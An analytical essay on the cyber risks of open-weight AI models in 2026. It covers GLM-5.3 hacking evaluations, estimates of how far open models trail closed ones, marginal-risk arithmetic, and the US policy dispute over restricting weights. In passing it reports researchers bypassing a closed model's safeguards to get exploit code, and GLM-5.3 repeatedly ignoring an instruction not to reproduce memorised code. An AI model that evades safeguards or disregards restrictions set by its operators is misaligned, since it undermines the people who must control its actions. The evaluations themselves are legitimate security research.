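Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. CAISI (2026), the part of the US standards agency NIST that tests AI models, found the model about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model Anthropic had released in February. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 cost roughly half as much to run as comparable American models, and security researchers worried that this would make advanced hacking possible for many more people.

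On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Selected security partners could use it in the meantime. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, who could not recall another Chinese lab publicly giving safety as its reason for delaying a release. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai published the weights after the two weeks under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use.

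Z.ai presented the release as help for defenders. It wrote that an open world "must also have an open shield", a version of the defence claim that resembles the argument in July's open letter for open-weight models. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.ai said its models had already found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, including some in the core of the Linux operating system. It also offered to have a GLM model scan open-source projects for bugs. But it acknowledged that it could not control how people altered or used GLM-5.3 once the weights were public.

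Two weeks is a short head start, because security researchers who report a flaw commonly give the software's maker 90 days to fix it, and customers then take more time to install the fix. The delay may also have had a commercial purpose. In the podcast *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (Lambert, 2026), the model tester Florian Brand says that developers of open models increasingly wait a few weeks before releasing a new model's weights. Customers who want the model sooner have to use the developer's own service.

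GLM-5.3's hacking skill was partly a design choice. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, calls the skill "emergent" and says it developed faster than the company expected. But Axios reports that Z.ai deliberately trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. The company may well have been surprised by how much the practice helped, but it would have expected some improvement.

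According to the model card, GLM-5.3 also has the same base model as GLM-5.2, so every improvement came from training after the initial training on text. Newer models may therefore be easier to improve at hacking than gpt-oss was in OpenAI's test. A well-resourced group that had downloaded GLM-5.2 might have made similar gains without publishing anything.

### What the tests measured

An attacker who wants to break into a system usually has to find a flaw and then build an exploit, a working way to use the flaw to do something the owner would not allow. In Z.ai's own figures, reported by KrASIA, GLM-5.3 was level with Anthropic's closed model Mythos 5 on CyberGym, which tests finding flaws (84.5% against 83.8%). GLM-5.3 was well behind on ExploitBench, which gives the model a flaw and tests whether it can build the exploit (54.4% against 78.0%).

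This pattern mildly supports the defence claim, because a model that is better at finding flaws than at exploiting them helps defenders slightly more than attackers. A programmer mainly needs to find a flaw in order to fix it, while a criminal also needs an exploit. Defenders do build exploits, often to convince a sceptical manager that a flaw is serious, but they can usually manage without them.

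The trend is less encouraging, because GLM-5.3 improved most at exploitation. Its model card reports exploitation scores more than double those of GLM-5.2. Japan's AI Safety Institute found much the same in October, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

Outside testers published their first results in September. On the 17th, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Twelve days later, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits without human help. It compared the model with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April as the first model able to do this for sophisticated attacks. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software.

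In the September tests, GLM-5.3 produced 50 working exploits in 410 attempts, a success rate of about 12%. Mythos Preview produced 56, or about 14% if it had the same number of attempts. The difference of six could easily be luck. A low success rate also matters less to an attacker who can run the model all night, because they need only one working exploit.

Fasano and colleagues also found GLM-5.3's safeguards weak, and anyone with the weights can remove those safeguards anyway. They concluded that the release significantly increased what malicious hackers can do, but accepted that defenders could benefit too. Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and sells closed models, has an interest in the first conclusion, just as Z.ai has an interest in its talk of a shield. But CAISI sells neither kind of model, and Z.ai said it delayed the release because GLM-5.3 was good at hacking. The dispute is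 about whether attackers or defenders gain more from that ability.

The security company Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could carry out a whole attack. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes 13 scenarios based on real incidents. In each, the model had to choose a route through a simulated network, link the steps together and recover from failures. It refused none of the scenarios and completed three at least once. In those three, it used one compromised application to reach internal services, operated several machines together and repaired its own tools when they broke. Irregular had not seen a better result from an open-weight model. GLM-5.2 had done best on short technical tasks, according to Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*.

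Three out of 13 is still a low score for somebody who wants the model to work alone. A skilled criminal who steps in when it gets stuck would probably do better, but the test didn't measure that.

Irregular's other results are a reason to doubt high scores for finding flaws. Its researchers planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs they examined, the model had made some use of the original code, which it remembered from training. Sometimes the memory gave it an early clue, and sometimes it only confirmed what the model had already found. A model that remembers the original code can spot a planted flaw by noticing what changed. This doesn't work for flaws that were already in the original code, which are the ones both attackers and defenders want to find.

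In another test, Irregular told the model not to output code from memory, but it repeatedly did so to get the right answer. This is a bigger problem for defenders than for criminals, because a hospital that lets an agent into its own network needs it to stay away from certain machines. A criminal has less reason to care if the agent ignores a limit in someone else's network. Irregular advises organisations to check how well a model obeys restrictions before giving it wider access.

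### How far open models trail closed ones

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to measure the gap in months between open and closed models. It gave models the same hacking tests and looked for the closed model that had scored about as well as each open one. The gap is the time between the two models' release dates.

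One set of tests had 70 short tasks, from problems a technically minded novice could solve to ones that usually need ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, at every level of difficulty. Another test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 computers. AISI thinks the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out a little under seven months earlier. AISI therefore estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months. It had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

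AISI regards the longer figure as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. Nobody was defending the simulated networks, so models might do worse against a well-guarded company. But the researchers made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, whereas a determined attacker would.

The estimate does not cover GLM-5.3. If GLM-5.3 really matches Mythos Preview at building exploits, the gap on that skill was a little under five months, which is within AISI's range. That would be significant because AISI had warned that its results did not predict whether open models would repeat the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and another closed model made in April.

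AISI describes the gap as preparation time. While only vetted defenders have the strongest models, they can find and fix flaws that everyone else's models will be able to find a few months later. A software company that uses the time well may have little to fear from GLM-5.3. But the gap does much less for a small clinic that hasn't updated its computers since the spring, because it doesn't have the fixes. Fixes can even make things worse for such a clinic, because anybody can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what the maker changed, and a capable model makes that comparison faster.

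Price also affects who benefits. At advertised rates, one long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, a weaker open model. Cheap runs help a volunteer who maintains a free program and wants to check all of it. They also let a criminal try thousands of targets that would not be worth $85 each.

### October's wave of disclosures

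Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes about open models, argued in early October that there were few signs that open models had made hacking much worse. Little seemed to have changed, he wrote, more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3. He said the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos Preview had become open-weight in April. There would have been more incidents, but he expected an acceleration rather than a sudden change in the level of risk. He thought people who had made the testable prediction that open models would cripple computer systems were "set up to be wrong".

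A month was a short test because criminals need time to build a new tool into their work, and victims often discover a break-in long after it happened.

Later that month researchers and companies disclosed so many serious flaws that people began to speak of "Black October". The flaws included PHP2Shell and one in GitLab, a service that programmers use to store and share code. Lambert and Brand asked on their podcast whether they had been wrong about open models. Five days later, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) wrote that he still largely stood by his view but was "nervous about it". He no longer thought "fine" was the right word for what was coming, which he described as an expensive, forced change in how the industry works with software. He noted that the chaos had so far been confined to companies running large digital products, and that he was not a security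 expert.

Lambert changed his mind by a sensible amount, because the disclosures are weak evidence about open models in either direction. A disclosure means that somebody found a flaw and reported it, which is what happens when defence works, and defenders had been searching with closed models since April. The partners who used Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws, over four times as many as Z.ai says its models found. Announcements from that work would eventually have reached the public even if Z.ai had released nothing. Lambert describes October as the moment when the cyber risks of AI started to materialise, and those risks include the risks of closed models.

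Actual attacks would be better evidence, but it is hard to find out which model an attacker used. Hugging Face had the intruder's complete log and still could not tell. Axios mentions a finding by the security company Dream that hackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. This is closer to the evidence a critic of open weights needs, but the software that directs an agent can be open-source while the model it uses is closed. Dream also reported the attack before the weights of GLM-5.3 were public, so the attack can't have resulted from that release.

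The clearest result tied to GLM-5.3 is a demonstration in which the research group Epoch AI used the model to make a website that could take files from the computer of anyone who opened it in Firefox. Lambert notes that finding the exploit is only one of several steps, and that a criminal would still have to get people to visit the site. The demonstration shows that people can build a dangerous attack with an open model, but it is unknown how many criminals have done so since August or how many attacks defenders have prevented with the same model.

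### Counting what a release adds

One can also judge a model release by its marginal risk, the issue in the horsepox dispute. One starts with a particular threat, such as break-ins at companies, and estimates how many would happen without the release, given the tools attackers already have and the defences already in place. One then estimates how many would happen with the release, after defenders have had a chance to respond. The marginal risk is the second estimate minus the first. It can be negative, because defenders may use the model too.

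The framework does not assume that attackers or defenders will win. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report on AI and computer security, argues that the advantage is not fixed, that it will vary between AI tools, and that developers and governments can measure and influence it.

How much the release of GLM-5.3 helped attackers depends on what one assumes would have happened without it. Another strong Chinese open model that summer, Kimi K3, had already done better than GLM-5.2 in preliminary British and American tests reported by NIST. The developer of K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, promised to release that model's weights by 4 November. If K3.1 Pro is at least as good at hacking as GLM-5.3, Z.ai gave attackers that ability only about ten weeks early. But every developer can excuse itself by pointing to the next one, and the same excuse would work for each of the ten hypothetical biology papers.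 A government considering one rule for all open-weight developers has to ask what would have happened if none of them had released their models, in which case attackers would probably have waited longer.

A column in Lawfare makes the futility claim in its strongest form. It calls keeping such models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and argues that governments should concentrate on making computer systems more secure. Improving security is good advice whatever happens to open models. The column may also be right that the battle is unwinnable in the long run, but it leaves out the value of a delay. Even if everybody eventually has the ability, it matters whether attackers get it before or after hospitals have installed their updates.

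The following figures are hypothetical and serve only to show how the calculation works. Suppose that a release gives attackers an ability five months earlier than they would otherwise have had it. In each of those months they carry out 40 break-ins that they could not have managed without the model, while defenders use the same model to prevent 25 others. Each break-in costs the victim $2 million. Then:

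net cost = months × (added break-ins − prevented break-ins) × cost of each

= 5 × (40 − 25) × $2 million = $150 million

The result becomes negative when defenders prevent more than 40 a month. If they prevented 50, it would be 5 × (40 − 50) × $2 million = −$100 million, so the release would have saved $100 million. With steady rates like these, the number of months affects only the size of the result. Evidence that a release brought an ability forward by two months instead of five would therefore show that its effect was smaller, but not whether the effect was good or bad.

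The two kinds of break-in may not cost the same. If the 25 that defenders prevent would have cost $3.2 million each, because most of the targets were hospitals, the savings would be $80 million, which equals the cost of the 40 added break-ins at $2 million each. Counting only incidents would still make the release look harmful.

The rates will probably also change over time. An attacker can use a flaw as soon as the model finds it, while a defender has to write a fix, test it and get people to install it. Suppose attackers still add 40 break-ins a month, but defenders prevent 10 in the first month, then 25, 40, 55 and 70. Over five months both totals reach 200, so the net cost is zero. But the first two months alone have a net cost of $90 million, and the victims in those months may not be the people who benefit later. This early loss is the best argument for giving defenders a model before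 everyone else. In this example, a head start of two weeks would remove only some of the loss, and a head start of a few months would remove most of it.

AISI estimates that open models take four to seven months to catch up with closed ones. The five months in this example is instead how much sooner attackers get an ability because of the release, which also depends on rival open models and on how easily people can trick closed ones.

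Nobody knows the other figures either, and it is easy to overcount on both sides. The 25 should include only break-ins that defenders could not have prevented with a closed model. Large companies with early access to Mythos Preview already had something at least as good as GLM-5.3, so most of the benefit must come from others, such as volunteers who maintain free software and organisations that cannot send their data elsewhere. The 40 should leave out attacks that criminals could have carried out with GLM-5.2.

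Simple counts may also understate the gains to both attackers and defenders. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe argues that no single task holds most criminal groups back. He says they could use a private model at every stage of an attack, with teams of agents working under loose supervision and no provider watching. If he is right, a test of exploit-building alone will understate what attackers gain. Defenders' gains are undercounted because a flaw fixed in the first month stays fixed after the fifth, so part of the benefit falls outside the period the calculation covers.

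The formula would also leave out GLM-5.2's work at Hugging Face, because the break-in had already happened. Including it would require estimating how much more damage the intruder would have done, or how much longer the clean-up would have taken, if the staff had needed days to read the log.

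## The 2026 dispute over restricting open weights

Nobody had reliable figures for such a calculation in the summer of 2026, when American officials began considering restrictions on open-weight models. The companies that opposed restrictions used some parts of the neutral tool argument and dropped others. Many of their supporters saw Anthropic as the main opponent, but Anthropic had used part of the same argument a few weeks earlier to defend a closed model.

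### From an export order to an open letter

The first restriction was on closed models. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was available to everybody, and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of security partners. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from both models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality at login, so it switched both models off worldwide.

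According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department had not treated access to a model as an export before this order. A January 2025 rule had covered model weights, but the Trump administration chose not to enforce it.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and prompted the model to find several software flaws and write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that this level of ability was "widely available from other models". It later tested other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker ones found the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

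This was a form of the substitution claim, because an attacker without Fable 5 could have done the same thing with another model. The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights* quotes a letter in which about 100 security experts added the defence claim, complaining that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". Z.ai released GLM-5.2 within days and cited the order as evidence that customers could not rely on American models.

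The government let selected partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights. It scored near the top of industry tests and cost far less than comparable American models, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban Chinese AI Models*. Four days later, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that officials might try to ban the leading Chinese models. In 2025 the officials had considered putting Chinese AI companies on the Entity List, which would have cut off American access without a licence. They had also considered letting American companies host Chinese models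 only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Colleagues worried about stifling innovation had stopped these plans, but some of those colleagues had since left.

Officials also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, or training one model on another's answers. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reports that the Treasury secretary said sanctions were "on the table", and that two well-informed observers, one of them at OpenAI, doubted that distillation could explain how good Kimi K3 was.

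On 24 July, 25 companies, including Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft, signed Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). OpenAI, Google and SpaceX joined over the weekend, and the list of signatories eventually grew to more than 150. Dario Amodei published Anthropic's reply on 27 July, the day Moonshot put Kimi K3's weights online.

### What the companies argued

The signatories conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of them and altered copies are hard to trace, and did not claim that weights are neutral. They argued that publishing weights lowers costs, strengthens competition and gives customers control over their own data. In other words, they thought openness moves power from a few companies to many, which resembles Rogaway's view of cryptography and differs greatly from Pitt's view of bridges.

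The responsibility claim hardly appears in the letter either. The signatories came closest to it when they asked for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", which suggests waiting until someone has misused a model.

They did make almost the whole neutral tool argument about distillation. Developers use the technique for many legitimate purposes, they wrote, so the law should target unlawful copying and not distillation itself. Amodei agreed with this remedy, even though the White House had accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model. His agreement is understandable, because a company that sells access to a model can watch for customers who send it millions of suspicious questions and close their accounts. Nobody is in a position to find misusers after a developer has published a model's weights.

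The letter relies most heavily on the defence claim. The signatories argued that attackers use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability. This is true, but a closed developer can also meet that need through an access programme for vetted security teams. To justify publishing the weights, the signatories also had to show that such programmes leave out too many defenders. The Hugging Face break-in earlier that month is decent evidence for this, because closed services refused to analyse the attack.

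The signatories also compared open weights with open-source software, whose code anybody can inspect for flaws. The comparison is only partly sound. Nobody can read a model's billions of numbers the way a programmer reads source code and proposes a correction, though researchers do learn a great deal by experimenting on them. Open-source projects also depend on users installing the corrected version, and a criminal who has a model without refusals will not replace it with a safer one.

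Their argument about concentration is stronger. They warned that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure", and the June order had just demonstrated one. A single government letter led Anthropic to cut off customers around the world who had done nothing wrong. Officials could not have cut off people running GLM-5.2 on their own machines. Critics of open weights worry about this because those people could include criminals.

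### Amodei's reply

Amodei wrote in Anthropic's statement that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that models without dangerous abilities were "a public good". He opposed banning American businesses from using Chinese models, partly because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". This is the futility claim, and it is a good argument against that ban. In the formula for harm prevented, p would be close to zero because the people bound by the rule are not the ones planning attacks.

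He rejected the defence claim as a general rule, and thought it at least as likely that wide access would help attackers more. His example was biology. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while protecting a population would take years even if everything went well. He wanted to settle such questions by testing rather than by assumption. His argument partly answers the signatories, because they had discussed only computer security and gave no reason to think biology would turn out the same way. But testing can settle only part of the question, because pre-release tests measure what a model can do, not how quickly hospitals install updates or governments make vaccines.

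Instead of a ban, Amodei proposed compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also wanted tighter controls on advanced chips for China and action against industrial-scale distillation. Scott Alexander complained in Astral Codex Ten that the statement was ambiguous, because the industry expected open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If a test fails any model that is dangerous once someone removes its safeguards, it could eventually become an undeclared ban on every leading open-weight model.

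The Next Web accused Anthropic of inconsistency. In June the company had argued that restricting Fable 5 denied an ability to people who followed the rules without removing it from the world, and the signatories made much the same argument about open weights in July. But the article also gave a good answer, which is that Anthropic was asking to keep selling access to a model it controlled. If the Amazon technique had proved dangerous, Anthropic could have blocked it for everyone, as it later did. The substitution claim can be equally true of open and closed models, but a mistake about it is much harder to correct once the weights are public.

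### Who stood to gain

Nearly everyone in the dispute had money at stake. Anthropic sells closed models, so cheap open ones could push down its prices, and chip controls would hold back some of its strongest competitors. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but said this had never been his goal. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and outside adviser to the White House, wrote that the leading closed labs wanted the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". An anonymous source told Axios that leading labs or their allies had proposed a ban every three to five months. The source did not name the labs, so the claim neither confirms nor refutes Amodei's denial.

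The signatories had interests too. Nvidia sells the chips on which people run open models and, according to *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Gladstein, 2026), has also acquired Hugging Face, where many people download them. Amazon and Microsoft rent out computers. Many of the smaller companies on the list build products on models that others paid to train, and a ban would raise their costs. OpenAI and Google mainly sell closed models, but the letter did not commit them to publishing anything.

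Open weights give Chinese developers a way into foreign markets. Uren cites a product director at Z.ai, who said in 2025 that the company needed to be open "for people to use our models". The Chinese government also benefits. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* describes the government's support for open weights as partly a hedge against American restrictions on chips.

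These interests are a reason to check what each company says about the risks, but they don't show who is right. Anthropic would profit from restrictions, and Nvidia from openness, whether or not open weights are dangerous.

### Arming 8.3 billion people

In late July, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that a "balance of power" was the foundation of safety and that AI should therefore be widely available. David Wroe, a fellow at an Australian security institute, responded in Open Forum's *Balance of terror*. He compared the plan to giving all 8.3 billion people on Earth "very big guns" and hoping that the good ones would outshoot the bad. He said that gun death statistics had already discredited the slogan about a good guy with a gun. He also noted that Zuckerberg had made an exception for biological threats, and asked how reliable the strategy could be if it did not cover the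 worst case.

Within days, the gun-rights writer Knighton (2026) replied in *Anti-Gun Argument Used to Discourage Widespread AI Really Means Put AI Everywhere* that totals of gun deaths combine murders, suicides, accidents and justified killings, so people can learn little from them about how guns are used overall. He contrasted those totals with an estimate of 500,000 to about two million defensive gun uses a year. He wrote that if Wroe had no better argument, everyone should have AI, "even our pets".

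Knighton is right that the defence claim cannot be tested with a total of deaths alone, because the test also requires knowing how much harm guns prevent, which Wroe did not discuss. But Knighton's own figures are no better for this purpose. His lowest number is about eight times the estimate from the government's crime survey, and a count of defensive uses does not measure how much harm the guns prevented.

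We could learn little about AI models even from perfect gun statistics. A gun protects its owner mostly by frightening or stopping an attacker who is already there, whereas a model protects a computer by finding the flaw before an attack. One volunteer's correction can then protect millions of people who have never used the model. Wroe leaves this out of the comparison and is therefore too pessimistic about computer security, at least for organisations that install corrections promptly.

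The comparison may be too mild for biology. If one person in 100 million wanted to start an epidemic and could do it with a model's help, there would be 83 such people among the world's 8.3 billion. An armed bystander may stop a gunman, but everyone else cannot stop an epidemic just by having the same model, because somebody still has to make and distribute a vaccine.

Wroe also exaggerated how many people would be armed. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights would fill 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each, so running the model takes far more than a home computer, though people can rent the machines. Wroe's most persuasive point was that even if attackers and defenders eventually reached a balance, there could be serious damage before then. That point does not depend on how many people have the model.

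### The dissident's laptop

Alex Gladstein, who helps activists use AI through the Human Rights Foundation, thinks encryption is a better comparison. He asks readers to imagine a dissident planning a protest at night. If she uses a closed service, its developer can read her questions, a government can demand them, and a spy can steal them. She may also be unable to pay, since that normally requires a credit card from a bank the company trusts. A model on her own laptop avoids both problems. Gladstein says activists have already used AI to build online museums for political prisoners and apps that help the families of jailed dissidents.

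This is an argument from defence, but the attacker is a state and the target is a person's privacy. For the same reason, vetted access cannot replace open weights for everyone. A hospital can apply to a trusted-partner programme, but a dissident who applied would have to identify herself to a foreign company that her own government might pressure. A downloaded model, like a cipher, protects fraudsters as well as dissidents.

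The argument supports some releases more than others. The dissident needs a model that fits on her laptop, and Gladstein admits that models small enough for a phone are not yet powerful enough to run the assistants activists need. Kimi K3 is too large for her to run at home. A rule that covered only the largest models would therefore deprive her of little at first, though it might deprive her of more as developers learned to fit the same abilities into smaller models.

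Gladstein is less convincing about who his opponents are. He asks why the top American AI companies oppose open weights, but OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft had all signed the letter he praises.

### Waiting for a first small disaster

Alexander thinks open weights will probably prove too dangerous in the long run, but he doesn't want to campaign against them now. He argues that governments hate preparing for disasters and tend to overreact after one happens, as they did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. People who want precautions should therefore save their influence for dangers that would give no warning. He counts a takeover by superintelligent AI among these dangers, because such a system would hide its intentions until it could win.

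He expects plenty of warning from crimes committed with open weights. If criminals use a model to do billions of dollars of damage, he thinks governments will act long before the internet collapses. He argues that even bioterrorism would probably start small. The median number of deaths in the attacks by non-state groups that he looked up was zero, and he expects AI to make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. He predicts that the government will panic and "ban everything" once somebody has killed two people with AI-assisted anthrax. He also wants to give supporters of open weights a chance, because he thinks people who depend on a few companies' AI could end up as "corporate serfs".

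Alexander himself raises the best objection, which is that bioterrorist attacks are rare and AI improves quickly, so there may be no small attack between the twofold stage and the thousandfold one. Suppose attempts happen independently, once every two years on average, and the interval lasts 18 months. There would then be about a 47% chance (e^−0.75) of no attempt in that time, and so no warning. Alexander answers that AI would also make attacks more frequent, and that hacking alone would alarm people enough.

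Alexander says less about what a ban could do after the warning. It would stop later releases, but the model used in the attack and every other model published by then would stay on thousands of computers. Waiting is therefore safe only if no model released before the ban can cause a catastrophe. If open models trail closed ones by about six months, as Alexander estimates, governments could see from the closed models what was coming. But this would help only if they acted on that evidence before a disaster, and his theory is that they won't.

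### An estimate of 100,000 deaths a year

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt reached a similar political conclusion from much more pessimistic estimates. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), he considered models that could significantly help amateurs, such as people with an undergraduate science degree, make biological weapons. He estimated that releasing their weights would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, compared with a world in which only well-guarded closed models had these abilities.

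Greenblatt's estimate comes mainly from a small chance of a very large disaster. Like Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate for flu research, it is the chance of a pandemic multiplied by the deaths the pandemic would cause. Greenblatt took Covid's toll as 30 million and thought that open weights would raise the yearly chance of a comparable pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of 0.1 points gives 30,000 expected deaths a year. To reach 100,000, the increase would have to be about 0.33 points, or some of the pandemics would have to be much worse than Covid. He stressed that the figure was very uncertain and depended largely on how many slightly competent bioterrorists there are. Valuing each life at $1 million to $10 million, he put the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year and doubted that the ordinary benefits of open weights were that large.

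He still thought that release would probably do more good than harm. He put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30% and believed open weights would reduce it slightly, because researchers outside the big companies could study the models and the public would learn what AI can do. He reasoned that even a small reduction in so large a risk could outweigh 100,000 deaths a year. So he advised people worried about takeover not to campaign against releasing these models. He would not campaign for release either, because it would certainly lead to deaths and its benefits were uncertain.

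A reader challenged the weakest step in a comment under the essay, saying that safety researchers had barely used the largest open models of the time and mostly worked with much smaller ones. If so, a developer could publish the small models and withhold the large ones, which would preserve most of the research and avoid much of the danger. Greenblatt replied that he expected researchers to use bigger models in future, but agreed that the benefit was quite uncertain.

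The estimate also depends on what else governments and developers do. Greenblatt guessed that removing virology from the training data might cut the risk to a half or a third of its size, and that much better DNA screening could eliminate most of it as long as models stayed at this level of capability. He would change his mind about release once models could speed up AI research by about half or copy themselves and survive without human help.

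Greenblatt and Alexander accept far more of the case against open weights than the companies do, and neither considers the models neutral tools. Both still advise against fighting for a ban, because they think the fight would take a lot of resources and other dangers matter more.

### Testing before release

The American government started with voluntary tests. In an executive order of 2 June, it asked companies to submit their most powerful models up to 30 days before release, according to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). A detailed framework followed in early August, but the White House did not publish it. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models and explicitly does not restrict open ones after release. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a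 De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only".

The framework therefore examines only the models whose developers can still correct a mistake. Leaving out open-weight models is defensible as industrial policy, because it spares their American developers a burden that Chinese rivals would not share, but it is hard to defend as a way of reducing risk.

Two bills in Congress would go further. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill, would set up federal oversight of the most advanced models. A Senate bill, described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, would require government testing above a certain amount of computing power. The Just Security article suggests allowing models into the American market only if they pass such tests, wherever they come from.

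Testers who apply one test to open and closed models have to decide which version of each model to examine. Fable 5 reaches its users with filters and monitoring, so it makes sense to test it with them in place. An open-weight model needs a harder test, like the one OpenAI gave gpt-oss after removing its refusals and retraining it.

Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after launching the model as a service, and Z.ai waited two weeks with GLM-5.3. A government could use that interval to run a quick test of a foreign model through the developer's service, without the developer's help. But it could not retrain the model before the weights came out, and it would have no power to delay their release. Amodei accepts that testing would need China's participation to work. He thinks China might agree to testing for biological weapons risks, since those weapons threaten it as well.

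### Tiered release and export controls

Anthropic already practises tiered release with Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Tiered release gives large defenders a head start, but it also lets a company or a government decide who counts as trusted, which is the concentration of power that the signatories and Gladstein fear.

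Export controls can stop a closed model within hours, as the June order showed, but they are nearly useless against a file that is already public, as officials learned with PGP in the 1990s. Khawam (2026) concludes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce those risks, but only if applied at the right chokepoints.

The clearest chokepoint for AI is the supply of chips, which encryption lacked. Training a leading AI model takes an enormous number of advanced processors, whereas Phil Zimmermann could write PGP on an ordinary computer. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese AI companies from using such processors remotely. The Select Committee on the CCP welcomed it in *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026). According to Johnson's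 *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), the rule also restricts sales to outside data centres in countries under an arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries.

Controls on chips apply before there is a model file to copy, so the futility claim is weaker against them. But they slow a Chinese company that trains a harmless translation model for the public as much as one that builds a secret model for the army, and they do not affect models people have already downloaded.

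### Bans

The effect of a ban would depend on whom it applies to. Forbidding American companies to use Chinese models would do little to stop criminals, but it would greatly affect firms that choose those models because they are cheap and can run on the firms' own hardware. Forbidding American websites to host the files might do slightly more, much as Civitai's ban on models of real people probably put off some casual users. Forbidding developers to publish dangerous weights would do the most to limit new releases, but an American law cannot bind Moonshot or Z.ai in China.

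An American law that required a licence to publish weights might also violate the First Amendment. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech and recommends building protections for speech into any regulation either way. Under the test the Third Circuit set out for gun files, weights that merely make a computer run would have a weak claim to protection, though researchers who publish weights for others to study would have a better one.

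### The rules in December 2026

No general American rule forbids publishing or downloading open weights. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, advised the government to monitor the risks of open weights but not to restrict them yet. It was judging much weaker models, however. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the government had put no Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation by mid-October 2026, though it was restricting Chinese models in other ways, such as through procurement rules. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance urged lawmakers on 2 December to protect access.

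The European Union regulates open weights more directly. Its AI Act of 2024 exempts developers from some paperwork if they publish a model under a free licence, but not if the model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether the weights are open or closed. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2026. The duties apply to Chinese developers that offer their models in Europe, though collecting a fine from a company with no European business would be difficult.

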